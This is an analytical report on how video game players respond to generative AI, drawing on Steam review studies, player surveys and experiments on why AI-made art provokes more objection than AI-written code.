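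The researchers weighted their sample of 600 reviews so that 70% were negative, because earlier research had found that negative reviews contain more specific detail. Only about half of all the reviews of these games that mention AI were negative. The researchers also weighted the sample towards finished games, and half of the reviews came from people who had played for less than two hours. The themes therefore show which views exist among reviewers, but not how common each one is.

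Three people with experience as players and as game researchers sorted the reviews. They first worked through 35 of them together, discussing disagreements and refining their definitions until they agreed closely. They reached a score of 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then divided the other 565 among themselves and checked some of one another's work. The result was five themes:

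| Theme | What reviewers wrote about |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | Visible mistakes, robotic voices, uncorrected text, unfair prices and, rarely, bugs that they blamed on AI-written code |
| Ethical resistance | Harm to artists, and the fear that AI art will become normal |
| Acceptance | Modest uses of AI, and games built around it |
| Transparency and trust | Disclosures that were missing or that played down the use of AI |
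| Rising expectations | Games that should have used AI and did not |

The method has other limits. The sample favors reviews that other users liked, which may be angrier or funnier than most. Taking one review per game stopped a few popular games from dominating, but it gave a game few people play the same weight as a hit. The search term "AI" also matches complaints about badly programmed enemies, and none of the filters removes these. Most importantly, only 4.7% of the reviews of these games mention generative AI. The other reviewers may not have noticed it, may not have cared, or may have disliked something without knowing AI made it.

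Bazzaz and Cooper call poor quality the dominant negative theme, though they give no counts. They argue that players treat mistakes as evidence about the developer. A six-fingered hand, for example, looks bad and also suggests that nobody cared enough to check it. One reviewer wrote that it didn't matter whether a developer lacked the skill to make proper assets or the money to hire someone who could. The decision to use AI made the game look bad, the reviewer said, and this came across as "insulting".

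Players can object to a lack of transparency without disliking AI. One developer disclosed that AI had generated some of the audio, and a reviewer who noticed AI elsewhere in the game objected to the dishonesty. A player could be happy with AI music and still resent being misled about the pictures.

Players who find AI assets in a game may come to distrust the rest of it. One reviewer said that even the assets not made by AI felt as if they had gone through "a plagiarism engine". The same reviewer said that if AI had not made the songs on the game's radio, a serial killer must have written them. Another accepted that real people had worked hard on a game, but saw AI in the art and music, suspected it in the script, and asked what the point was of engaging with any of it.

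The first reviewer said that the game was "absolutely dripping" with AI, and the second said that AI made up most of what players see and hear. Their reviews are good evidence that heavy use of AI can ruin the reputation of everything else in a game, but not that one or two AI assets will. The false suspicions about a portrait in *The Alters* suggest that a small lapse can also do this. In both situations, the people harmed include artists whose work players wrongly dismiss.

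### Poor results and objections of principle

Players use "AI slop" for careless, ugly work, but also as an insult for anything made with AI. Bazzaz and Cooper's team found these two uses the hardest to tell apart. When a reviewer wrote only "AI slop", the three people reading the reviews disagreed about whether the reviewer was judging the quality of the work or rejecting AI as such.

The two objections call for different remedies. A developer can satisfy someone who dislikes a deformed hand by fixing it, with or without AI, but someone who thinks an artist should have had the job won't be satisfied until the developer replaces the picture with human work. Better AI models would therefore remove many complaints about flaws but hardly any about replacing artists.

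Some reviewers vote down games they enjoyed because they contain AI art. One called a game close to "a perfect 100/100" but could not morally recommend it because some of its scenery contained AI artwork. The reviewer said this did not affect how the game played, but objected that buying and praising such games sets a precedent. Another reviewer found a free game reasonably fun but gave it a thumbs down, arguing that AI art becomes more normal each time nobody resists it, and that large companies will then feel freer to "screw artists over".

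Neither reviewer was warning others about a bad game, and the second had not paid. Bazzaz and Cooper call such votes consumer activism. Other reviewers promised to change their votes if the developer removed the AI content, and many said they would prefer worse art by a person to polished art by a machine, which concern for quality cannot explain.

This test doesn't fully separate objections to the use of AI from objections to quality. The reviewer who loved the game still called its AI artwork "slop", so the pictures may have looked bad as well. Another said they had loved a game until its developer turned to AI, but "it sucks now". The new content may have been worse, or knowing how it was made may have spoiled it. To tell which, researchers would need to show people the same asset under different labels. Rae's experiment did this with texts, and the AI label lowered readers' opinion of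 the creator but not of the text itself. That result is consistent with an objection to how the work was made, though the texts were not from games.

Reviewers who objected on principle mainly said that AI takes work from artists and that each use makes the next one more acceptable. Some also said that AI companies had trained their models on stolen work, or that AI was flooding Steam with poor games. A few mentioned the environment.

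A studio can address only some of these objections. Embark's contracts covered the use of its actors' voices, and a studio could also pay artists for permission to train an image generator on their drawings. This would do little for other artists who lose commissions. The worry about precedent is even harder to address, because it applies even to a small picture that harms nobody, such as a poster on a wall in the background. This worry helps explain why some players object to uses of AI that seem trivial to developers.

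### Uses that players accept or ask for

Some of the 600 reviewers liked how developers had used AI. They most often approved of AI used in moderation, where it added something useful or new, but some also enjoyed games built around it. One loved holding conversations with AI characters and considered the developers pioneers of a new kind of game. In such a game, AI lets players do something a writer could not provide, because no writer can prepare an answer to everything a player might type. Players then judge the AI by whether the conversation is entertaining.

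Another reviewer called AI slop disgusting but made an exception for a developer who had used AI to upscale a game's original artwork. The reviewer did not think the upscaling had replaced "real, genuinely created game assets". Reviewers were also more patient with early access games, which developers sell before finishing them. One assumed that a developer was using AI art as a placeholder until a "real artist" could take over.

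Bazzaz and Cooper conclude that developers should use AI to meet players' needs, not to make development cheaper. This explains the enthusiasm for AI characters, but it fits upscaling and placeholders less well, since both save time and money without creating a new way to play. These reviewers seem to have accepted AI because it left the artist's job intact, or seemed likely to. Players may therefore tolerate some cost-cutting, as long as they don't think it has replaced an artist.

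A small number of reviewers complained that developers had not used AI, or had not used it well enough. One disliked a game's lazy translations and argued that the developer could have fixed them all in two hours with AI. Another criticised a computer companion's old-fashioned synthetic voice because newer AI models could imitate real people perfectly. The two-hour estimate is too optimistic because it leaves no time for someone who knows the language to check the result, and other reviewers in the sample complained about the lack of such checks. But these players judged the translation and the voice only on quality, and they would have accepted better AI as a solution.

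## What surveys say about how many players object, and to which uses

Steam reviews and public disputes show why some players object to generative AI, but they come from people who chose to speak up. Surveys also reach players who don't, though the results differ greatly. In one survey, 85% of players disliked generative AI in games, while in another, no more than 10% of adults disliked any particular use of it.

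The 85% figure comes from Quantic Foundry, a market research company that studies why people play games. It asked 1,799 people between October and December 2025, and 63% chose the most negative answer. The company has rarely seen such lopsided answers in a decade of surveying players. In 2024, 79% of its respondents had a negative view of games based on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

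Other researchers found much less hostility. The research firm MIDiA surveyed a representative sample of 6,300 players in late 2024. According to Elliott's *New research*, 19% were negative, 20% were positive, and 60% were neutral "as long as the game is good". A year later, the market research firm Circana asked US players how AI-made art, dialogue, text or music would affect their interest in buying a game. Just over 25% said they would be less likely to buy it or would refuse to, according to Outlook Respawn's *Do Gamers Care About GenAI?* The consultancy BCG (2025) surveyed about 3,000 players and found the most resistance to AI-made art and animation, which 10% of adults viewed negatively.

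In the summer of 2026, Simon Carless of GameDiscoverCo, a firm that analyses how people find and buy games, asked about 3,800 Steam users how they felt about buying games with an AI disclosure. He reports in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* that about 43% had no big issue with it, 26% were neutral and 31% viewed it negatively.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Subject of the question | Negative answers |
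|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDiA, in Elliott | Late 2024 | Representative sample of 6,300 players | Developers' use of generative AI | 19% |
| Quantic Foundry | October–December 2025 | 1,799 people who had taken its online profile | Generative AI in games | 85% |
| Circana, in Outlook Respawn | December 2025 | US players | Buying a game with AI-made content | Just over 25% |
| BCG | Published December 2025 | About 3,000 players | Particular uses of AI | 5% to 10% of adults |
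| GameDiscoverCo, in Carless | June–July 2026 | About 3,800 committed Steam users | Buying a game with an AI disclosure | 31% |

### Why the results differ so much

Quantic Foundry's survey had 1,799 respondents, though some press reports make it look about a thousand times larger. The company invited people who had just seen their results from its Gamer Motivation Profile, a five-minute online questionnaire that tells people what they enjoy in games, to answer some extra questions. *The Numbers Are In* (Sarnowski, 2026) gives the survey 1.75 million respondents, which is the number of people who have taken the Profile.

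The sample would be large enough if the company had picked respondents at random, since the margin of error would be less than two percentage points. But people who seek out a questionnaire about their taste in games are unusually interested in games. According to GamesMarket, 74% of the sample were core players and another 21% were hardcore players. About 90% played on PC and only 30% on phones, although BCG estimates that mobile games bring in half of the industry's revenue. At least the respondents had not come forward because of AI, since only some of the extra questions were about it.

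Enthusiasm for games does not explain the whole gap. Carless describes the GameDiscoverCo respondents as more committed than the typical Steam user, yet only 31% of them were negative. MIDiA found that people who play every day were also neutral if the game was good. How a company recruits enthusiasts may also matter. GameDiscoverCo recruited people through giveaways and asked the AI questions only of those who had entered a previous giveaway. People who repeatedly enter giveaways may care more about getting games cheaply than about how developers make them.

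The questions also differed. Quantic Foundry asked about attitudes, while Circana and GameDiscoverCo asked about buying, and a player can dislike AI art but still buy a game that contains it. MIDiA's neutral answer came with a condition, so someone who expects AI to make games worse could honestly choose it. MIDiA also interviewed eight players and found that even neutral ones could have reservations. One 35-year-old American was happy for developers to use AI to add trees to a scene but would not play a game if its use of AI might eliminate creative jobs.

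GameDiscoverCo's survey probably made players look more relaxed about AI than they are, because none of its five answers suited someone who strongly dislikes AI but might still buy a game that uses it. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* reports that 23.4% of respondents had "absolutely no problem" with AI, 19.6% were fine with it, 25.6% were neutral, 23.3% were "not super keen on it" and 8.1% would not consider playing a game that used it.

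MIDiA and Quantic Foundry must have reached different kinds of players, or opinion must have changed in the year between their surveys, because wording alone can't explain the gap between their results. Even if all of MIDiA's neutral players had really leaned negative, the negative share would have been only 79%. Timing can't explain the gap between Quantic Foundry and Circana, because both surveyed players in December 2025.

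BCG's figures are so low partly because, as the firm points out, respondents had not yet experienced the features they were judging, and an endlessly varied quest is easy to like as an idea. BCG also advises game companies and describes AI as "a generational opportunity" for them, so its reassuring conclusion warrants some caution.

About a fifth to a quarter of players object, according to MIDiA and Circana. Their estimates are the best for players in general because both tried to reach beyond enthusiasts. The share is higher among the most committed PC players, but the two available estimates, 31% and 85%, are too far apart to show how much higher.

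Circana's analyst Mat Piscatella called the opponents "a vocal minority", and most of the other players in the firm's survey were neutral or unsure. Fewer than 10% said that generative AI would make them more interested in a game, and more than twice as many said it would put them off.

### Which uses players dislike most

Quantic Foundry's respondents were most negative about AI-made artwork, music, sound effects, stories and dialogue. They were less negative about dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which a game becomes easier or harder depending on how well the player is doing. For that use, 26% were positive, 24% were neutral and the remaining half were negative.

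Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Who embraces AI in play?*, found a similar dislike of AI art in a very different group. They recruited players through Chinese social media and asked them to rate eight uses of AI from 1 to 5. The 771 people whose answers they kept were 23 years old on average. Art assets got the lowest average rating, though it was still slightly above the midpoint of 3.

| Use of AI | Negative, Quantic Foundry | Negative among adults, BCG | Average acceptance out of 5, Hsu and colleagues |
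|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Among the most disliked | 10% | 3.21 |
| Quests and stories | 77% | 7% | 3.72 |
| Characters and dialogue | 83% (dialogue) | 5% | 3.82 |
| Difficulty adjustment | 50% | – | 3.77 |

AI art is unpopular in all three surveys, but opinions of AI dialogue differ. Dialogue is one of the most disliked uses in Quantic Foundry's survey and the least disliked of the three uses BCG reported, while AI characters tied for the highest rating in the Chinese survey. These results probably differ because respondents imagined different things. Hsu and colleagues asked about "intelligent" characters whose speech and behaviour AI controls, and BCG described characters with memories and personalities. Quantic Foundry's respondents may instead have pictured a studio using AI in place of a writer. Some Steam reviewers likewise enjoyed talking to AI characters but complained about unedited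 AI text.

A companion study, *It depends on where AI is used* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports players' reasons. In it, 310 Chinese players aged 17 to 34 wrote their opinions of the same eight uses. The researchers discarded blank answers and those that only accepted or rejected a use, which left 1,856. Two researchers sorted a fifth of these independently, agreed on a list of reasons for each use, and then sorted the rest.

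Complaints about art mostly concerned creativity and feeling. In about 15% of the answers about art, respondents called AI assets unoriginal, and in as many they called them poorly made. They found the assets inauthentic or lacking in emotion in another 13%, and missed a sense of connection with a creator in 11%. But the most common reason, given in 35% of the answers, was that AI benefits developers, for example by making work faster or cheaper.

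For game systems, players worried more about whether AI would work properly. The most common complaint about difficulty adjustment, in 10% of answers, was that it would balance the game badly or inconsistently. Others feared that it would interrupt the rhythm of play or take away their freedom to choose a difficulty. Of the answers about rules and game elements that AI changes during play, 14% mentioned damage to the game's balance or stability. Some of these complaints would apply to any automatic system, with or without AI. A player who wants to earn a victory may dislike a game that quietly becomes easier. That dislike may also explain some of the opposition to difficulty adjustment in Quantic Foundry's survey.

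The list of reasons for disliking AI art has no category for artists losing work, which was a main objection of principle among the English-language Steam reviewers. Copyright appeared in only 3% of the answers. Objections of principle may be less common among young Chinese players, or the researchers may have grouped them under broader reasons, such as a lack of respect for players.

Hsu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages apply to players in general. They also labelled one of the eight uses "art assets", but their questionnaire asked about "art, voice acting, or text assets" in a single item, so the answers cannot show whether players mind AI voices or text less than AI pictures.

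Average ratings can also hide groups with opposite tastes. In the survey of 771 players, Hsu and colleagues described each person as a mixture of seven extreme profiles, then assigned everyone to the closest one. About 43% were closest to a profile that accepted every use more than average, and 11% to one that accepted every use less. Another 14% liked AI characters and difficulty adjustment but rejected AI-made stories and assets, while 18% were fairly open to AI assets but strongly rejected AI moderation of players' behaviour. Some profiles changed considerably when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data, so the exact shares are uncertain.

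### What players have said about AI-written code

Of these surveys, only GameDiscoverCo's has published results about programming. Circana's question named only content that players see or hear, and neither study by Hsu and colleagues included code among its eight uses. Quantic Foundry's published results also omit code. A reader asked the company to include it next time, saying that developers widely use AI for programming in ways players can't see.

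GameDiscoverCo first asked whether developers should disclose their use of coding helpers such as Claude Code, which Valve does not require. Of those who responded, 56% thought they should, 8% disagreed, and 37% were neutral or did not care. It then asked people to describe in their own words which uses of AI they were comfortable with. In about 51% of the 2,100 usable answers, people accepted some uses but not others. Programming was the most common acceptable use, with about 239 mentions, compared with 119 for prototypes and placeholders and 101 for tedious or repetitive tasks.

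These results suggest that players who distinguish between uses of AI often find code acceptable, but they don't show how many players feel that way. The 239 mentions are about 11% of the usable answers, and the people who didn't mention code may have accepted it, rejected it or not thought about it. If Carless presents the questions in the order they were asked, the one about coding helpers may also have reminded people of programming just before they wrote their answers. A better test would ask the same players to rate AI-written code and AI-made art on the same scale, which none of these researchers did.

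Players can accept AI-written code and still want developers to disclose it. Forty-four percent of the respondents said they read disclosures in detail, and another 45% said they glance at them. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose their use of AI for pictures and sound, and 55% thought that only some developers, or fewer, disclose it. This distrust fits the way players check disclosures against the games themselves, though people may be quick to ask for more information when asking takes no effort.

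### Differences between players

Women were more negative than men in both the Quantic Foundry and MIDiA surveys. Quantic Foundry found that women and non-binary players were about 25% to 30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer. Given the make-up of its sample, this implies that roughly 74% of women and non-binary players and 58% of men chose it, so most men in the sample were strongly opposed too. The gender difference is more credible because MIDiA found one in the same direction in a much broader sample.

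The surveys disagree about how attitudes vary with age. In Quantic Foundry's sample, 3% of players aged 13 to 17 had a positive view of generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 18 to 24 and 22% of those aged 45 or over. But the youngest group had only about 70 people (4% of the sample) and the oldest about 36 (2%), so about two people in the youngest group and eight in the oldest had positive views. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the groups are too small to measure it precisely.

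MIDiA found the opposite, with players aged 55 and over more likely to see AI negatively than positively. BCG also found that children and young adults were much more receptive, and often enthusiastic about characters that behave like real friends. Their broader samples are a better guide to players in general, but Quantic Foundry's result may still be right for young enthusiasts, who may spend more time in online communities where people criticise AI.

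Players' tastes in games were only weakly related to their views on AI. Quantic Foundry's respondents were slightly more favourable to AI if they cared about making their characters more powerful (a correlation of 0.15), and slightly more hostile if they cared about stories or about customising characters and surroundings (−0.12 for each). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 2% of the variation in attitudes. Still, the pattern fits the stronger dislike of AI in creative work. The link with customisation also held among women alone, and the link with power among men alone, so the pattern does not simply reflect the difference between the sexes.

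Players who object to AI in games may still use AI themselves. In the Chinese ratings survey, the most sceptical group reported less familiarity with AI than other players but was more likely to use it for programming or work. Hsu and colleagues regard this result as tentative because they tested many possible associations.

### Whether opposition is growing

Quantic Foundry's surveys suggest that attitudes worsened sharply. From April to December 2024, 46% of respondents were negative about AI-generated quests and dialogue. In late 2025 the company asked about the two separately, and 77% were negative about quests and 83% about dialogue.

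The true change may be smaller, because the questions differed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the item was in a varied list of game features, while in 2025 it was in a set of questions about generative AI. People who have just given their opinion of the technology may judge its uses more harshly than people who come across one of them in a list. The 2025 version also split the item in two, but that cannot explain the rise, because both new figures are far above the old one.

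Circana found a much smaller change. The share of US players whom generative AI would put off rose from about 22% in March 2024 to just over 25% in December 2025, while the share it would attract fell slightly. Neutral answers rose to more than half, and far fewer people were unsure, according to theGeek's *Most Players Do Not Care Much About Generative AI in Video Games*.

The consultancy Bain surveyed 5,339 players in June 2026 and found signs that opposition was softening. In its *Gaming Report* (2026), 42% said they were more comfortable with the industry using AI than a year earlier, 44% felt the same, and fewer than one in seven were less comfortable. Among players aged 13 to 17, 59% were more comfortable and 33% had not changed their minds. The teenagers' answers are hard to reconcile with Quantic Foundry's survey six months earlier, in which almost no teenagers had a positive view.

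Part of the conflict arises because Bain measured change in players' comfort with AI. A player who hated AI in 2025 and merely disliked it in 2026 would count as more comfortable. People also had to remember how they had felt a year before, and the question covered all AI, not just generative AI. Bain's *Gaming's next winners will be built on player focus* (2026) presents the result alongside advice to use AI to prototype faster and understand customers better. Players may mind those uses less than AI-made pictures.

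Enthusiasts may also have become more hostile while most other players got used to AI. Bain's survey is recent enough that it could reflect a real improvement in opinion since the 2025 surveys. Even if it does, nearly a third of GameDiscoverCo's respondents still viewed AI disclosures negatively that summer.

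## Why AI-written code draws less anger than AI-made art

When GameDiscoverCo asked Steam users which uses of AI they were comfortable with, the most common answer was programming. GamesHub's *Will Opposition to AI in Video Games Make AAA Games Unsustainable?* also describes AI coding as getting "something of a free pass" compared with AI that replaces artists. The difference is puzzling, because the same language models write both dialogue and code, and a studio can use them to save a programmer's wages as easily as a writer's.

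Five explanations are plausible. Players rarely see code. They may value art as a person's expression and code only for what it does. Programmers have a long tradition of sharing their work, while many artists never agreed to let anyone copy theirs. Artists, writers and actors have also campaigned against AI more publicly than programmers have. A studio can test code and fix it, whereas people judge a picture by how it looks and how much care they think went into it. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

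### Players rarely see code

Players see a game's art as the studio finished it, but they usually don't get the code as the programmers wrote it. Before release, a compiler typically translates the code into instructions for the processor and discards the programmers' comments. The compiled code contains no sign of AI use as clear as a sixth finger in a picture. Crashes aren't clear evidence either, because human programmers also cause them. Steam's AI label seldom helps players identify AI-written code, since Valve exempts tools that developers use behind the scenes.

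Players seem to object less to AI-written code than to AI-made art even when they know about it. The people in the GameDiscoverCo survey who called AI use in programming acceptable knew that developers use it this way, so the invisibility of code is probably not the whole explanation.

Some critics object even to AI art that players never see, though players should forgive it too if they forgive AI-written code because it is out of sight. According to Indie Games Devel's *Reflections on AI, generative tools, and the false dichotomy in game development*, the Indie Game Awards withdrew its top honours from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* over AI-generated placeholder textures that the studio had since replaced.

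Most players never see a game's code, which helps explain why so few disputes about it begin. The arguments over *Call of Duty* and *The Alters* spread because someone posted a picture, and players have no equivalent picture of AI-written code. Their silence is hard to interpret, because players who would object to AI-written code but don't know about it behave just like players who don't mind it. If this explanation is right, people who do read code, such as modders, who make unofficial changes to existing games, should complain about AI-written code more than ordinary players do, and some do complain.

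### Art as expression and code as function

A character's portrait can show the taste and personality of the person who drew it, while most players just want the code that displays it to work. If this difference helps explain the gap in anger, we would expect people to care more about having a human maker for art than for code, even when they know how both were made and the results are equally good.

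The marketing researchers Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni tested a general version of this idea before generative AI became popular, in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (2021). They expected the preference for human work over a machine's to be stronger for products with high symbolic value, which people use partly to express their beliefs or personality.

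In one experiment, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo at a studio or having one removed at a clinic. They could choose a human or a robot working under human supervision, and the researchers told them that both gave identical results. The students preferred the human in both situations, but more strongly for getting a tattoo.

The next experiment kept the product the same and changed its purpose. The researchers asked 322 people to imagine they were doctors buying a poster of a skull, either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. Participants saw two drawings and read that a human had designed one and an algorithm the other. The researchers swapped these descriptions for half of the participants to measure how much the description changed people's interest in each drawing. They later ran a similar experiment with 402 people, who chose between a human painter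 and a drawing robot.

In the last experiment, 201 people imagined buying either frames or lenses for their glasses. Humans or robots could make the item, at the same price.

| Choice | More symbolic version | Less symbolic version | Preference for human work, more symbolic | Preference for human work, less symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo | Getting one | Removing one | 5.03 out of 6 | 4.03 out of 6 |
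| Poster, human or algorithm | Decoration | Teaching | 2.08 points | 1.05 points |
| Poster, human or robot | Decoration | Teaching | 2.32 points | 1.01 points |
| Glasses | Frame | Lenses | 4.47 out of 6 | 3.69 out of 6 |

For tattoos and glasses, a score of 3.5 means no preference. The poster scores measure how much more willing people were, on a seven-point scale, to buy a drawing when they believed a human had made it.

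The glasses are the closest match to a video game because frames and lenses are parts of one product. People wanted a human to make the frames, which others would see on their face, but had no clear preference about the lenses, which correct their sight. A player could likewise want human-made characters and not care whether a human wrote the code that loads them.

The first poster experiment also suggests that dislike of machine work matters more than admiration for human work. People liked the supposedly human-designed drawing about equally for decoration and for teaching, at 4.39 and 4.30. The supposedly algorithm-designed one scored 3.25 for teaching but 2.31 for decoration. This pattern fits a backlash against AI art better than it fits a general fondness for handmade things.

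Granulo and colleagues attribute their results to a desire for uniqueness. Participants wanted frames to be more original and uncommon than lenses, which statistically explained part of their preference for human work, while differences in how much quality mattered to them did not. In the second poster experiment, the effect was stronger among people who cared more about being different from others.

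This part of the theory applies less well to games, since everyone who buys a game gets the same pictures. But players do complain that AI art is unoriginal, including many of the young Chinese players Hsu and colleagues surveyed.

The experiments are also limited as a guide to games because people made imaginary purchases, the machines were robots or an unspecified algorithm, and nobody chose between human-written and AI-written code. The researchers think the study is worth revisiting because of generative AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

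*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. The experiments found that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. One experiment used four Facebook advertisements, offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

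The researchers could also change how people saw a task. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that a dating algorithm got more clicks from an advertisement claiming that the best way to choose a partner is to use objective data than from a neutral one.

Castelo and colleagues did not list programming among their tasks, but it resembles the objective ones because a program can visibly succeed or fail. Their explanation is that people expect algorithms to be bad at work that seems to need feelings. If so, people should become more accepting once they learn that machines can do such work. That happened in an experiment in which participants predicted the value of a stock index. They relied on an algorithm much less when the researchers described the task as a matter of feelings and intuition, but the difference disappeared among people who had read that algorithms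 can make art and music and understand emotions.

Opposition to AI art has not disappeared in this way, even though image generators can clearly make attractive pictures. Some Steam reviewers say they would choose worse art by a person over polished art by a machine, so doubts about the machine's ability can't explain their objection. The results of Granulo and colleagues fit this objection better, because participants preferred human tattooists even after reading that the robot would do equally well.

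Steam reviews offer weak support for the importance of expression. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) compared positive and negative reviews of 70 games with an AI label. The odds of finding the word "soulless" in a negative review were about 13 times the odds of finding it in a positive one. This odds ratio was about 11 for "slop", 6.5 for "lazy" and 3.5 for "stolen". In reviews of games without the label, the closest words were general insults such as "trash" and "garbage".

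However, people call games soulless for many reasons, and the comparison group was small, with negative reviews from only 19 games. A wider set of AI-related words appeared at a rate of 22.3% in negative reviews of labelled games and 17.2% in those of unlabelled games. That difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13 percentage points. Wiesinger and colleagues also did not separate complaints about art from those about code.

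Many programmers would reject the idea that code is merely functional. Indie Games Devel argues that code is an art form with its own rhythm and structure, and that games have always combined art with engineering, as when animation turns physics into movement. This describes programming well, but it doesn't show that players see code the same way. A player can love how a character jumps without thinking of the jump as a programmer's personal work.

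A harder problem for this explanation is that some of the disputed art is barely expressive. Most people would learn little about an artist from a background poster or a wall texture, yet Sega's disclosure of AI-made background assets in *Crazy Taxi: World Tour* drew criticism. Players may think artists should make every picture in a game, even those that show little personality.

### Consent and copying

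Many artists object that AI companies trained image generators on their work without asking. Indie Games Devel mentions two lawsuits, one by a group of American artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and one by the picture agency Getty Images, which accuses Stability AI of using millions of its images without a licence.

Programmers are more accustomed to strangers using their work. They publish libraries of ready-made code for others to build on. A typical game may combine a commercial engine with dozens of these libraries and with methods from academic papers. Some programmers may therefore see a model that learns from public code as an extension of this sharing.

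But programmers can share code without giving up all rights to it. The MIT licence, one of the most common, lets people reuse code if they keep the copyright notice. The GPL also requires anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source code under the same licence. If a model reproduces such code without the notice, this may breach the licence.

In November 2022 a group of programmers made that argument in court, suing GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI coding assistant trained on public code. They said it reproduced their code without the credit and licence terms they had required. By mid-2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims. Their objection closely resembles the artists', but it has hardly featured in disputes about games.

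Consent does not seem to be players' main concern. *Arc Raiders* was a partial test, because Embark Studios licensed its actors' voices and many players still objected to the synthetic lines. Concern about consent would also extend to code from models trained without permission, but players rarely mention where such code came from. Copyright also rarely came up in the Chinese players' answers about AI art.

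Artists care a great deal about whether they consented to AI training on their work, and some players have adopted their argument. The word "stolen" is more common in negative reviews of AI-labelled games than in positive ones, and Bazzaz and Cooper found reviewers who complained about stolen training material. But consent cannot explain much of why players react differently to AI art and AI code, because AI companies trained both image and code models partly on work whose makers had not agreed to it.

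Indie Games Devel suggests that the debate would change if AI companies revealed their training data and used material only with consent. That might satisfy many artists but, judging by the experience of *Arc Raiders*, fewer players.

### Jobs and public campaigns

Artists and performers have made clear to players who loses when a studio uses AI. Video game actors in the American union SAG-AFTRA were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over protection from AI. Artists posted protests and filed lawsuits. Actors also have fans who know their names and voices, while few players could name a programmer who worked on their favourite game.

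Players repeat these campaigners' arguments. One Steam reviewer quoted by Bazzaz and Cooper wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." The reviewers they quote on AI-written code complained about bugs or incompetence and did not mention programmers' jobs.

GamesHub guesses that people think of artists as struggling and of coders as having "a license to print money", though it says this image of coders is certainly wrong in the current job market. The games industry cut about 44,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025, according to figures collected by Madanamootoo and Alla. The figures don't show how many of those jobs were in programming or how many were lost because of AI. In GDC's 2026 survey, 6% of respondents affected by layoffs said their company had given AI as a reason. Companies may prefer to blame restructuring, so this is probably not a reliable measure of AI's effect.

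A related claim is that programmers accept AI because they find it useful. If so, artists should have a much worse opinion of it. GDC has asked game professionals whether generative AI is good or bad for the industry:

| GDC survey | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18% | 21% |
| 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| 2026 | 52% | 7% |

GDC changed its survey in 2026, so the exact size of the last increase is uncertain. But the share of respondents with a negative view had already risen by 12 points the year before, and by 2026 they were a majority.

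Opinions of generative AI differed surprisingly little between professions. In the 2026 survey, 64% of people in visual and technical art thought it was bad for the industry, as did 63% of those in design and writing and 59% of programmers. The five-point gap between artists and programmers could be partly due to chance. Even if it is real, it is far too small to explain why players react so differently to AI-made art and AI-written code.

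Programmers can use AI and still think it harms their industry. Coding help was one of the most common uses of AI in the same survey. Some may feel they have little choice. Bazzaz and Cooper cite interviews by Vimpari and colleagues in which game professionals described an "adapt-or-die" situation and worried about copyright and lost jobs. In another study they cite, Boucher and colleagues found that people early in their careers cared as much about their fellow developers and the future of their profession as about whether the tools worked well. Some independent developers expect a "new golden era" in which anyone can make games, while others consider AI-generated assets poor.

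Programmers' private opinions therefore don't explain why players tolerate AI-written code, but the lack of a public campaign by programmers might. When programmers who dislike AI use it without complaining publicly, players hear little about their objections.

In *ORIBA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) studied amateur artists who draw their own characters and share them online. Many of these artists' communities forbid AI-generated images but consider language models neutral and acceptable. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that played an artist's character in conversation and left all the drawing to the artist. The 14 artists who tried it generally found that it helped them imagine their characters, and seven made new art inspired by the conversations.

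Unlike many game players, who object to AI writing as well as AI pictures, the artists in these communities object to AI drawing, which is their own craft, but accept AI help with the backstory. A community of writers might do the opposite. This suggests that a community's most vocal members influence which uses of AI become unacceptable there. In games, artists and actors have been more vocal than programmers. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, however, because nobody has measured whether players who follow artists' and actors' campaigns are more tolerant of AI-written code than of AI-made art.

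### Testing, effort and care

A programmer can run AI-written code, see whether it works and correct it. Automated tests can repeat thousands of these checks after each change. No similar test shows whether a picture is good, so people have to judge it by looking, and their beliefs about its maker can affect what they see.

One such belief concerns effort. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2004) proposed that people use the effort behind something as a clue to its quality, which they called the effort heuristic. In their first experiment, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought it was worth more money.

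In the second experiment, participants compared two abstract paintings. The researchers told half of them that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and told the others the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts did so as much as everyone else.

The third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. Participants rated a piece more highly if they thought the blacksmith had worked on it for 110 hours rather than 15. The effect was stronger when the picture was blurred, so effort seems to matter more when quality is hard to judge. That could help explain why people care more about the effort behind art, whose quality is a matter of taste, than about the effort behind code, which only has to work.

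Later research makes the effect look less dependable. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues to reproduce the first two experiments. They reproduced the result for the paintings but not the one for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results.

Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent, and found that this belief changed what they inferred from the artist's effort. Neither belief helps AI art much, because someone who typed a short description has shown little effort and no skill at drawing.

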